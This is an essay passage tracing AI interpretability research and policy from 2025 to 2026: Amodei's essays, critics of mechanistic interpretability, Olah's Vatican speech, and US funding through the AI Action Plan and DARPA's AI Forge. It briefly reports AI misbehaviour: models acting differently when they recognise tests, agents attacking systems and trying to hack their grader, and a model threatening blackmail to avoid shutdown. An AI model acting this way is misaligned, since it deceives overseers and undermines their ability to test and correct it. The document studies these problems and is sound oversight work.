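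He also thought opacity made it hard to persuade anyone. Researchers had got models to lie in somewhat artificial experiments, but Amodei said nobody had yet caught one that had developed, in natural conditions, a general intention to deceive people to gain power. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he could sympathise with both. He expected the "smoking gun", if there was one, to come from interpretability. This is the theory about threat models on Nanda's list. Amodei doubted that companies would slow down for safety with so much money at stake, but thought truly compelling evidence might make it just possible.

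Amodei's optimism came from recent results. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and had amplified one of them to produce a version of the model that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. More recently, it had traced some circuits, in which features activate other features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to activate one for Austin. Amodei thought this work could lead to an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, as a doctor does with a patient.

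In a footnote he warned against training a model directly on the results of the scan, because the model might learn to look healthy without being healthy. Olah in 2019 and Shah in 2022 had both hoped to use interpretability during training, so this was a real limit on what the tools could do.

Finally, Amodei argued that interpretability research had to catch up with AI models soon. He believed that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

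### What he reported, what he predicted and the 2027 goal

Amodei reported the features and circuits that had been found and was frank about their limits. Even a small model might contain a billion concepts, and 30 million is about 3 per cent of that. Researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions. He conceded that there was still a gap between these findings and practical value. His main evidence of progress was an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a fault that colleagues had planted in a model.

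Amodei's comparison of interpretability to an MRI was a prediction. In 2025, he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A company can have a goal without expecting to reach it, and this goal's date was several years earlier than the one he was willing to bet on. The goal and the prediction may be consistent, since the models of 2027 could be easier to check than the "very advanced AI" in the prediction. But a reader who remembers only the earlier date will think Amodei promised a working scan by then.

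He did not define "reliably", "most" or "problems". If Anthropic planted 100 faults in its models and its tools found 80, it could say it had met the goal, but the tools might still miss most faults that arise naturally, and they might also flag many healthy models. Even fully meeting the goal would not guarantee safety, because the undetected minority could include faults that a deceptive model was hiding.

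Amodei felt "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", but Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) gives a bleaker account of the same period. It describes everyone as "back to feeling confused and miserable" by 2024–2025, after early successes on artificially simple models and tens of millions of dollars in funding.

### What he asked of companies, academics and governments

Amodei encouraged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He said that Anthropic would try to use it to win customers, and that competitors who disliked this should invest in it too.

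He told academics that the work resembled basic science and often needed little computing power, and he appealed especially to neuroscientists, whom Olah had wanted to recruit in 2019. He was puzzled that mechanistic interpretability sometimes met "substantial cultural resistance in academia", and cited a report that ICML had rejected a very popular workshop on the subject on seemingly pretextual grounds. If the report was true, he thought the rejection was self-defeating at a time when academics were looking for ways to stay relevant. But ICML turns down many workshop proposals, so the rejection may not have been hostile.

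He asked governments for little that directly concerned interpretability. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models, because the practice was too undeveloped for anyone to say what a law should require. He thought companies should instead have to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before releasing a model. He also asked for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China, arguing that if democracies had a lead of a year or two, they could use some of it to get interpretability working before building the most powerful systems.

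Amodei had supported export controls for years on other grounds, and he said that both policies were good ideas in their own right, so it is hard to credit interpretability with anything that followed. California and New York passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support. When Amodei explained that support in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he said the laws would let the public and scientists see risks as they emerged, and did not mention interpretability.

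### The objection from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thought the MRI was the wrong goal. The month after Amodei's essay, he and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron.

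They supported this with an argument about size. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and it will tend to lose the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

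They also thought the field had a poor record. One team found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different set of sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and advised planning on the assumption that the approach would fail.

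Their alternative was representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. They pointed out that a real MRI works at this level, showing blood flow in regions of the brain without being able to trace a thought. Hendrycks had helped to develop the method, so he was promoting his own work too. The two sides are closer than they sound, because the features that Anthropic extracts are also patterns across many neurons. The critics also overstated one point. The newsletter edition of the article says that DeepMind had given lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, while the website version says only that it had done so with sparse autoencoders.

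The argument about size is a strong objection to seeking a complete explanation of a model, but Amodei's scan did not require one, just as a doctor can find a tumour without explaining the whole body. The classifier that worked on Hubinger's insecure-code model tested for only one thing, but the researchers who built it already knew what to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong cannot tell which details are safe to ignore, so the point about unusual cases still holds in that situation.

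A few months later, Potts observed that people had once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and said this made him wary of dismissing any field. This is a fair answer to the advice to assume failure, but it is weaker as a reason for optimism, because he picked examples that had succeeded, and many fields that looked like dead ends did fail.

### The seller's interest

Anthropic sells the models that Amodei wants people to examine. Amodei wrote that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes financial work, and out of mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation, so a company that solved the problem would gain customers. Export controls would hold back his Chinese competitors. Less obviously, the prospect of a reliable scan of a model's internals within a few years makes it easier to justify building powerful models now. He began the essay by comparing AI to a bus that people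 can steer but can't stop, a belief that suits a company building AI. In the business press, VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* discussed Anthropic's research as a matter of company strategy, but also quoted an expert who called interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour.

Amodei's commercial interest does not make the essay wrong. He stated the motive himself, and companies do not usually sell a product by admitting that they don't understand it. Researchers with no stake in Anthropic agree that nobody can yet explain how large models reach their answers. His interest matters more for the forecast, because outsiders could not easily check whether interpretability was about to succeed. Amodei had one of the best views of the research, but he also had a great deal to gain from people believing the forecast.

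### Towards testing and a slower pace

Amodei published a much longer essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. In the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Interpretability was still prominent among the remedies. Amodei listed four defences against AI that acts against its makers' wishes: better training, interpretability, monitoring of models in use, and legislation. He compared interpretability to opening a watch that is ticking normally and finding a part that will fail next month. He wrote that Anthropic had begun to use interpretability tools in audits of new models before release.

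He also had a better argument than in 2025 for not relying on behavioural tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised during some tests that it was being tested. Anthropic's interpretability team found that a test model behaved worse when they altered its internal activity so that it would treat the situation as real. If other models are like this one, their good test results may be partly due to recognising that they are being tested.

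However, Amodei's near-term target had changed to training Claude, in 2026, so that it almost never went against the spirit of its constitution, a document setting out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. Interpretability would help check whether the training had worked. He twice wrote that interpretability had its special value "in principle".

By June, Amodei was asking for binding law. He wanted the US government to regulate the most powerful models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The government would require tests by qualified outsiders and could block a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The essay does not mention interpretability. An outside tester could use it to look for signs of a model escaping control, but in 2025 Amodei had thought it too immature to write into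 law, and the requirements he later proposed were for tests and audits.

In September 2026, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down, something he had compared in 2025 to stopping a freight train with your toe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports that he listed interpretability among the things that would benefit from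 the extra time. This was a change from 2025, when he wanted people to speed up interpretability research because AI development would not slow down.

Amodei had expected the evidence that could justify a slowdown to come from looking inside models, but when he changed his mind, he cited agents' observable behavior. He gave a similar explanation for a change in politicians' attitude, which in June he credited above all to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and the discovery that such models pose serious cybersecurity risks. This is only his account, and he has reasons to stress his own company's products. But he had championed interpretability as the way to prove the danger, so he would have had strong reason to mention an interpretability discovery if his team had made one.

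Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. The list doesn't name interpretability, but he wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on "how well we can look inside" a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi, 2026), called the view behind the essay an "operational excellence theory of alignment", which he thinks is inadequate. He meant the view that AI will be safe enough if its makers do their jobs well and take moderate care. On that view, interpretability is one of many things a careful company does.

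With 2027 a few weeks away, Amodei has not said in these essays whether the goal has been met. He did not mention it in January, when he reviewed what interpretability had achieved, or in June. The only figure he gave in both years, the number of features, changed little, from 30 million in one model to "tens of millions" in Claude. That number is a poor measure of progress, since a tool might need only a few features to catch a lie. A better measure would be how many unknown problems the pre-release audits have caught, which he did not report.

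### Olah at the Vatican

On 25 May 2026 Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter setting out Church teaching) about AI, and Olah spoke at its presentation. According to the transcript published by Anthropic (2026), he began by saying that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, worked under pressures that could conflict with doing the right thing: the need to make money and stay at the frontier of research, rivalry between countries, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He believed many people in the industry meant well, but said these pressures would always influence them.

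He concluded that the world needed people outside the industry to watch it closely and criticise it, and he asked religious communities, scholars, governments and others to tell the laboratories when they were failing. He suggested that the Church could help most with three matters. The first was how to share the gains with people outside a few wealthy countries if AI replaces a great deal of human labour. He said no mechanism exists for this. The second was helping families form some idea of what a good life alongside AI would be like. The third was the question of what AI models are.

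On the last of these he spoke as a scientist whose team studies what happens inside the models. He said they kept finding things that were "mysterious, even unsettling", including structures that mirror results from neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He did not know what this meant but thought it deserved continued attention.

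He also told the audience that AI models are not engineered the way bridges and aeroplanes are. In 2019 he had used bridges to explain why understanding part of something might make people uneasy about the rest. At the Vatican he followed that argument by using what he had learned to describe how much he didn't know.

### How far the expertise counted

Few people in the hall could have checked these findings, so they had to take Olah's word for them. Interpretability research let him describe what he had observed himself, when he might otherwise have seemed to be promoting Anthropic. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage* (2026) says that Anthropic treats his research role as its strongest claim to credibility on safety. That is the outlet's interpretation, and the article also attributes a sentence to him that is not in Anthropic's transcript.

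Olah had qualifications besides his research. *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a profile in Fortune, describes him as a co-founder of a company valued at $965 billion, with a personal fortune of just under $8 billion. Anthropic had also been holding conversations with religious leaders for some time. Astral Codex Ten jokes about the "superstar interpretability researcher" who got an audience with the Pope, then admits that this was "mostly unrelated" to the state of the research. Being a co-founder might have been enough to put him on that stage, where a university professor who had made the same discoveries might well not have appeared.

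The reactions of people with some influence support the same conclusion. Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, quoted in HuffPost's *Quién es Cristopher Olah* (2026), welcomed Olah's openness as a possible bridge between technology companies and the Church. Wagman (2026), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, asked what Silicon Valley and the Holy See know that governments do not, and quoted the passage about incentives. Olah did not need interpretability research to write that passage, and any founder could have made the same admission, though few had.

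Pope Leo agreed with him that models remain partly mysterious to the people who train them, but did not defer to him on his area of expertise. The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026) points out that Leo also wrote that AI systems merely imitate some functions of human intelligence, have no experiences and "do not feel joy or pain".

Olah apparently minded this a good deal. Hale (2026), in *NYT*, a post on the newsletter Letters from Leo, summarises a New York Times report of 29 September, according to which Olah saw an advance copy of the encyclical days before the launch and proposed withdrawing because of its statements about machine consciousness. Hale adds that Anthropic then lobbied the Pope's advisers, and that Leo refused to change his position. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) and Catholic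 Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* (2026) add little evidence because they rely on the same newspaper report. If the report is right, Olah's standing got him a hearing before a moral authority but no change in the text. Olah's speech cannot be why the encyclical calls for strong laws and independent oversight, because Leo had finished it before Olah spoke.

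### Whether he claimed too much

Some journalists thought Olah had contradicted his host. In *Anthropic Cofounder Travels to Vatican, Tells Pope They're Finding "Unsettling" Things* (2026), Tangermann contrasted the "internal states" with the Pope's denial and complained that Anthropic "appears to want it both ways", building technology that it calls dangerous while asking others to restrain it. The Decoder wrote that Olah "couldn't resist" hinting that language models might be more than statistical systems. Mowshowitz interpreted Olah the same way but agreed with him, writing in *RTMH* (thezvi, 2026) that the encyclical is wrong to deny that AIs can be minds, "as Olah points out".

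Olah had not said that, at least from the stage. An internal state functionally mirrors fear if it has some of the same causes and effects as fear. For example, researchers might find a pattern that becomes active when a user threatens to delete the model, and that makes the model's answers more cautious when they strengthen it. This would show how the pattern works inside the model, but not that the model feels anything. A network trained on human writing also has an ordinary reason to contain such patterns, since it must predict what frightened people write.

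The best reply to the critics is that Olah chose the word "functionally", said he did not know what the findings meant, and asked people from other disciplines to help interpret them. Keeping quiet about the findings would have been worse. Amodei had also argued in 2025 that researchers need to look inside a model to study its welfare. Its own reports cannot be trusted, he said, because a company might accidentally train it to say that it is fine when it isn't.

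But an audience can easily miss one careful adverb. Olah named no experiment and did not say how strong the evidence was or what a sceptical researcher would say about it. The doctor and blogger CT Lin, who uses Claude to track invoices, read about the Vatican meeting that autumn. In *Religious Scholars Met With Anthropic. What They Heard Stunned Them*, Lin (2026) reported feeling both terrified and excited, and wondered whether to start asking Claude about its mental health. Lin is only one reader, and an open-minded one. Yet the post is about consciousness and morality, and does not cover whether anyone can check a model for deception, which was Olah's original reason for looking inside models.

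### Whether mystery serves the industry

A year before the speech, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio had objected to this way of talking. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) argued that the black box consists of statistics too tangled to follow, and has nothing to do with moral reasoning. Anthropic had reported a test in which Claude threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Salvaggio replied that the testers had left the model a choice between blackmail and accepting the shutdown, and that it had produced text to fit the story. In his view, companies benefit when people find their products mysterious. He argued that awe makes a product its maker can't control look profound, when it would normally look shoddy, and draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

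Salvaggio granted that Amodei's statement about not understanding AI was accurate in context, and called interpretability "a real and fascinating area of research". His concession means that the mystery about how AI works is not just marketing. Andreessen Horowitz, a company with an interest in AI, had claimed that there was no such mystery. Olah asked for more scrutiny rather than less, and told his audience not to rely on the good intentions of companies like his.

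Salvaggio's other point, that interpretability is different from transparency, is harder to answer. Nobody yet knows how to read a network's parameters, but a company knows what data it trained on, how it chose that data, and what standing instructions it gives the model. It could publish all of that now. Olah asked for "informed critics" but offered them no new information. Four months later Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work in its offices, with access to its training processes as well as its finished models. That partly meets the complaint, but only a few evaluators would get this access, and the company still decides what everyone else sees.

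## Interpretability in US federal policy and other governments' documents

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what a national plan for AI should contain. Several groups replied that the government should pay for interpretability research, and the White House's plan, published in July, recommended it. Within a year two federal agencies had launched a research programme. This was the clearest case yet of a government acting on interpretability, although the administration presented the research mainly as a way to use AI in defence and stay ahead of other countries.

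### What researchers told the White House

President Trump made AI dominance official policy in January 2025. In March, David Bau, the Northeastern professor who helped start the New England workshops, sent a submission with Tom McGrath of Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at MIT. Their submission, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), began by saying that dominance would come from interpretability.

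They argued that many ambitious applications of AI would be impossible while models were black boxes that made unpredictable mistakes. They contrasted AI with medicine, where the leading companies understand genes and chemistry and do not have to guess at new drugs. They also cited AOL, which once controlled internet access for millions of people but lost out to companies such as Google that made the web "interpretable to people". This comparison was weaker because Google succeeded by helping people find web pages, which has little to do with explaining how a machine reaches its answers.

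Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that people will be like three-year-olds next to superhuman AI. In the submission's boldest claim, Bau and colleagues replied that, as experts, they could "report that human understanding of superhuman AI is both achievable and essential". They argued that anyone with access to an AI can inspect its calculations, which is impossible with a cleverer human opponent, so with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach".

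Researchers had extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human, and taught them to chess grandmasters, one of whom went on to become world champion. Others had found tens of thousands of features in Evo 2, a model of biology. These results are evidence that people can learn something from a system that outperforms them, but not that people can understand such a system well enough to know what else it has learned. Working out what a system's calculations mean is also harder than inspecting them.

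Bau and McGrath had co-authored the long academic list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability only two months earlier. Their submission gave a much more confident impression of the field, though it included a warning that interpretability would be harder than building AI and would take years longer. Unlike Andreessen Horowitz, which had told politicians that the black-box problem was solved, Bau and colleagues said that it was not. They exaggerated only how sure anyone could be of solving it.

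They asked for sustained funding, a working group on interpretability and control standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and computing resources reserved for interpretability research. They had a stake in these requests, since McGrath's company sells interpretability and Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, the project they singled out for funding.

### Studying a model without copying it

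The federal government was already paying for the Fabric through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research and awarded $9 million for it in 2024. The Fabric addresses a problem for academics who need to see inside large models. They often cannot afford to run these models themselves, and they can get only text answers from the best commercial ones.

If a company publishes a model's parameters, researchers can study everything the model computes, but competitors can copy it. The Fabric lets researchers study a model's internal activity without receiving its parameters. A researcher writes code that might record the activity in one layer while the model processes a sentence, or subtract a direction from that activity before the model continues. The code runs on the secure computers that hold the model, and the researcher receives the measurements.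 This access is enough to train a probe, for example, or to test whether the model uses what the probe finds. The owner can monitor what researchers do and limit how much they download.

However, a company has to agree to put its model on such a system, and most of the big American developers kept their models closed. Bau and colleagues wanted a national standard for this kind of access. They pointed out that researchers studying how models reason step by step were using DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with public parameters, because OpenAI did not let them look inside its own, better models. They said this had put Chinese AI ahead in the latest interpretability work for the first time.

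This was a clever argument to make to an administration worried about China. It also recast academics' longstanding complaint, that companies would not let them see inside their models, as a question of national competitiveness.

### The Federation's memorandum

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* made a similar case a little later. It cites Hendrycks and Hiscott's May 2025 attack on interpretability, so it came out at least two months after Bau's submission. A fellow on an AI safety policy programme wrote it with advice from Lee Sharkey, who had led the work on the list of open problems. It describes interpretability as a subfield of AI safety and mentions models that scheme against their makers or contain hidden backdoors.

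But the memorandum's main argument was about adoption. It quoted a national commission's 2021 warning that if AI systems were unpredictable, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. Interpretability might help engineers correct a model's outdated facts, remove secrets it had memorised, or block jailbreaks. A government that wanted to use AI in diplomacy or on the battlefield would need all of this even if no model ever schemed.

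The Federation recommended that the government make interpretability a strategic priority in its next national plan for AI research and fund it accordingly. It also said agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations to attack models meant for high-stakes work, then use interpretability to fix the weaknesses they found. Finally, it recommended that agencies buying AI for such work prefer systems that people can interpret.

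The memorandum acknowledged a difficulty with the third recommendation. A purchasing officer would need a way to rank two models by how well anyone understood them, and no accepted method existed. If one seller published a thousand named features and the other published none, the officer still would not know which model was less likely to fail.

The Federation was generally more careful than Bau and colleagues. It said that interpretability had attracted scepticism, that the research might not succeed, and that a good safety strategy needed many other components. It was less careful when it called interpretability the AI equivalent of an MRI. It cited Amodei, but he had presented the MRI as something the field might achieve one day.

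### The passage in the Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated version by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes the plan's short passage on interpretability, control and robustness. The passage states that people poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced models and often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It says this makes the models hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence or other settings where lives are at stake. It adds that breakthroughs in these areas would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains".

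The White House recommended three actions. The first was a technology programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models. The second was to prioritise the three subjects in the next national plan for AI research. The third was a series of hackathons in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, security and other qualities. The departments of defence, energy and homeland security would help organise these, along with CAISI and the NSF.

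This was close to some of what the government had been told. Bau and colleagues had also argued that black-box models make unpredictable errors, and that these errors prevent people from building some applications. They had paired interpretability with control, too. The second action is almost exactly the Federation's first recommendation.

The Plan gives less support to the other requests. The passage does not include a standards working group or computing reserved for interpretability. The Plan does support shared computing for researchers in general, which the NSF has continued to build up. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a new centre for this purpose. On access to models' internals, the Plan favours encouraging companies to release open models, partly because academics need them for experiments.

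The Plan recommended that agencies buy large language models only from developers who keep them objective and free of "top-down ideological bias", a condition aimed at bias rather than interpretability. In response, the Federation of American Scientists repeated its request about buying interpretable systems.

The passage recommends funding interpretability but provides no money for it. It does not treat interpretability as proof that a model is safe, since its argument is that people do not yet understand the models. It also does not require companies to explain or inspect their models.

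Most commenters liked the passage. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, put it "at the heart" of the Plan and described opacity as a national security risk. The AI policy think tank IAPS welcomed it and wanted the programme to cover more subjects that industry neglects. Caleb Withers of CNAS thought the defence establishment could use its demand for reliable systems to influence what developers build. But *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, still listed interpretability among the gaps where the government might need to do more.

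### Whether the submissions persuaded anyone

It is hard to tell whether the White House acted because the researchers wrote to it, since it was receiving similar arguments from several sources. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, also connected federal funding for work such as interpretability with competition from China. ARI (2025) called for powerful systems that are "reliable and stay under human control". Bau and colleagues had given the government permission to reuse their text without attribution, so even passages taken directly from it might not be credited.

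The Pentagon had also wanted explanations from AI for years. In 2016, before Distill existed, DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI. According to Brown's *DARPA Has Decided it Wants to Actually Understand A.I*, the agency wanted intelligence analysts to know why a system had recommended something. DefenseScoop's *How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’* (2023) describes a later effort to find AI that people could trust in national security work. The Federation acknowledged that its first recommendation echoed a 2019 federal research plan and the commission's 2021 report. A drafter could have written much of the passage from these documents alone.

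The best evidence would be testimony from whoever wrote the passage. The main staff drafter was Dean Ball, who worked at the White House for a few months in 2025 and had criticised rules that call for neural networks to be explainable. He had written admiringly about mechanistic interpretability the year before, so he may not have needed persuading. The passage also fits his earlier position, because it funds research into explaining models without requiring anyone to explain them.

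Ball gave another possible reason in an interview that September, after he had left. According to a summary by Wiblin, the interviewer, Ball thinks many measures against catastrophic risks also make products more reliable and reduce the harm AI is already doing, so people can support them without agreeing about the future. Interpretability is a good example, because a general who wants a dependable targeting system and a researcher who fears deceptive AI can both support funding it.

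None of this shows that a drafter read Bau's submission or the Federation's memorandum, let alone was persuaded by either. If interpretability research did have an influence, it may well have come through what Ball read before he took the job. That would be a modest success for the researchers who had spent years explaining their work in public, but it would not show that interpretability had made him take AI safety more seriously.

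### AI Forge

In January 2026 the organisers of AI Forge, the DARPA programme that the Plan recommended, brought together eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. In June they published 15 research challenges, five of them on interpretability. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the report that sets out the challenges, quotes the Plan's recommendation and says that it also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the Plan. So the Plan led to the programme, though this does not explain why the Plan recommended it.

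One of DARPA's interpretability challenges is to develop methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress, a goal Bau and colleagues would have welcomed. DARPA notes that many current methods show only that a feature and a decision are correlated. Another challenge is to automate explanations, because experts cannot analyse every model by hand. DARPA warns that a machine could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives", which would lead people to trust it too much. It wants continuous checks on the explanations to guard against this danger, which Segerie had described in 2023.

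The other three challenges have less to do with a model's internals. One is to find out why an AI agent made a mistake, using only records of what it did and without access to the model's internals. For example, an agent might order spare parts correctly for weeks and then send a shipment to the wrong base. The next is to follow an agent's goals, plans, memory and use of tools, which might or might not involve looking inside the network. The last is to find how people can check scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

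DARPA can include all of these because it defines interpretability broadly, as making an AI system's behaviour, decisions and effects understandable to people. Some interpretability funding may therefore go to work that the field's pioneers would call behavioural testing.

The sums are small. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, DARPA expected several projects a year, each lasting up to 12 months and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, gives a cap of $1.5 million per project for the first cycle, with computing on top. Five projects at that cap would cost $7.5 million, which is less than the NSF had already awarded to the Fabric and about 1 per cent of the more than $700 million that the NSF invests in AI each year. Interpretability would have to share this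 money with control and robustness.

Universities were still interested, and in late August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions, including West Point and Harvard. That number is weak evidence of interest in interpretability, because each university could submit only one proposal, on one challenge from any of the three subjects. A university with strong groups in both interpretability and security would have had to choose between them. By late August the first cycle had closed to applications, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the programme had no active projects and had published no results.

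In the second cycle, which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* described that autumn, the only two interpretability challenges are to predict failures early enough to act on them and to establish what caused them. The challenge about checking scientific results has moved to a new fourth subject, AI assurance. This makes the interpretability part more coherent but a smaller share of the programme.

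DARPA is also funding a different way to get explanations. Its CLARA programme, launched in February, aims to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that a system's conclusions come with explanations people can follow (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). If this worked for the tasks the military cares about, the military would have less need to reverse-engineer networks.

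### Safety ideas under other names

The word "safety" became less popular in Washington during these years. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and a month later the Plan condemned the Biden administration's approach to AI as dangerous. DARPA's press release for the launch, *AI Forge* (2026), and the matching NSF release said that research on the three subjects could speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies.

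The official vocabulary changed again in autumn 2026, when an executive order of 29 September directed agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Safety researchers had used the term for machines far more capable than people. NSF's *Super Intelligence* now says the agency has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s, so the term has become another name for AI.

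The ideas of AI safety gained more acceptance than the term itself. DARPA's report discusses agents whose learned goals differ from what their operators intended, and recommends designing secure systems on the assumption that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. It mentions AI scientists that go rogue and agents that learn to recognise and game tests, and it calls for tests that look for deception. It also describes goal misgeneralisation, of which Shah's team at DeepMind had collected examples. Many academics would have called much of this science fiction ten years earlier, but in 2026 DARPA was offering universities money to work on it.

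The LessWrong post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* shared the programme manager's letter and called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

However, interpretability does not seem to have introduced these ideas. Nearly all of them appear in the parts of the report about control and robustness, which the Plan had listed alongside interpretability from the start. By 2026, agents had also given officials many reasons to worry about control that were unrelated to features or circuits. Interpretability may have helped by making all three areas look like ordinary engineering, but nothing in the report indicates this.

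The government's interest in safety also had limits. DARPA defines AI control as making systems reliably carry out human intent, which does not restrict what a military uses them for. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, clashed with Anthropic over a contract that ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Ball told Persuasion that a senior official had considered the restrictions too onerous, and that the department then dropped Anthropic as a contractor and designated Claude a supply chain risk. The department was therefore sponsoring research into understanding and controlling AI while punishing the company best known for interpretability for insisting on its own safety limits.

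The US government funded both interpretability and research on untrustworthy AI, whereas a funder who respected interpretability but regarded other safety work as science fiction would have funded only interpretability. But the government valued both kinds of research for making AI usable, and it did not extend the same respect to people who wanted to restrict how AI is used.

### What governments accept as evidence

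American officials now test models to find out whether they are dangerous. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often removed safeguards first so that evaluators could see what a model could do.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach with companies. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits the makers of the most capable models to evaluating them for serious risks. The methods it gives as examples are mostly tests of what a model does, such as question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and simulations. The code does not fund interpretability,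 and a company can follow it without showing that anyone understands the model's internals.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of some 30 countries, summarises research for governments. It deliberately recommends no particular policies, so it neither funds interpretability research nor calls for others to fund it. It favours layering several safeguards because each of them can fail. Under that approach, interpretability findings could add to the evidence from tests, but would not on their own give a government grounds to approve a model.

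## What the tools can support: tests at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

A government or company that uses interpretability findings alongside behavioural tests needs to know how far to trust the findings. Much of the best evidence comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which built some of the field's most ambitious tools and also published many of the results that lowered expectations of them. The debate has mostly been about sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into features.

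### How a sparse autoencoder learns

To train an autoencoder, researchers run a large amount of text through a language model and record the activity h at one layer for each token. To calculate each feature's strength zᵢ, the autoencoder multiplies h by that feature's set of weights, adds a constant and sets any negative result to zero. Each feature also has a direction dᵢ, a list of numbers as long as h. The autoencoder rebuilds the activity as ĥ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ, the sum of a constant c and each direction multiplied by its strength.

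At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, adjusted the weights and directions to minimise the average of this loss:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

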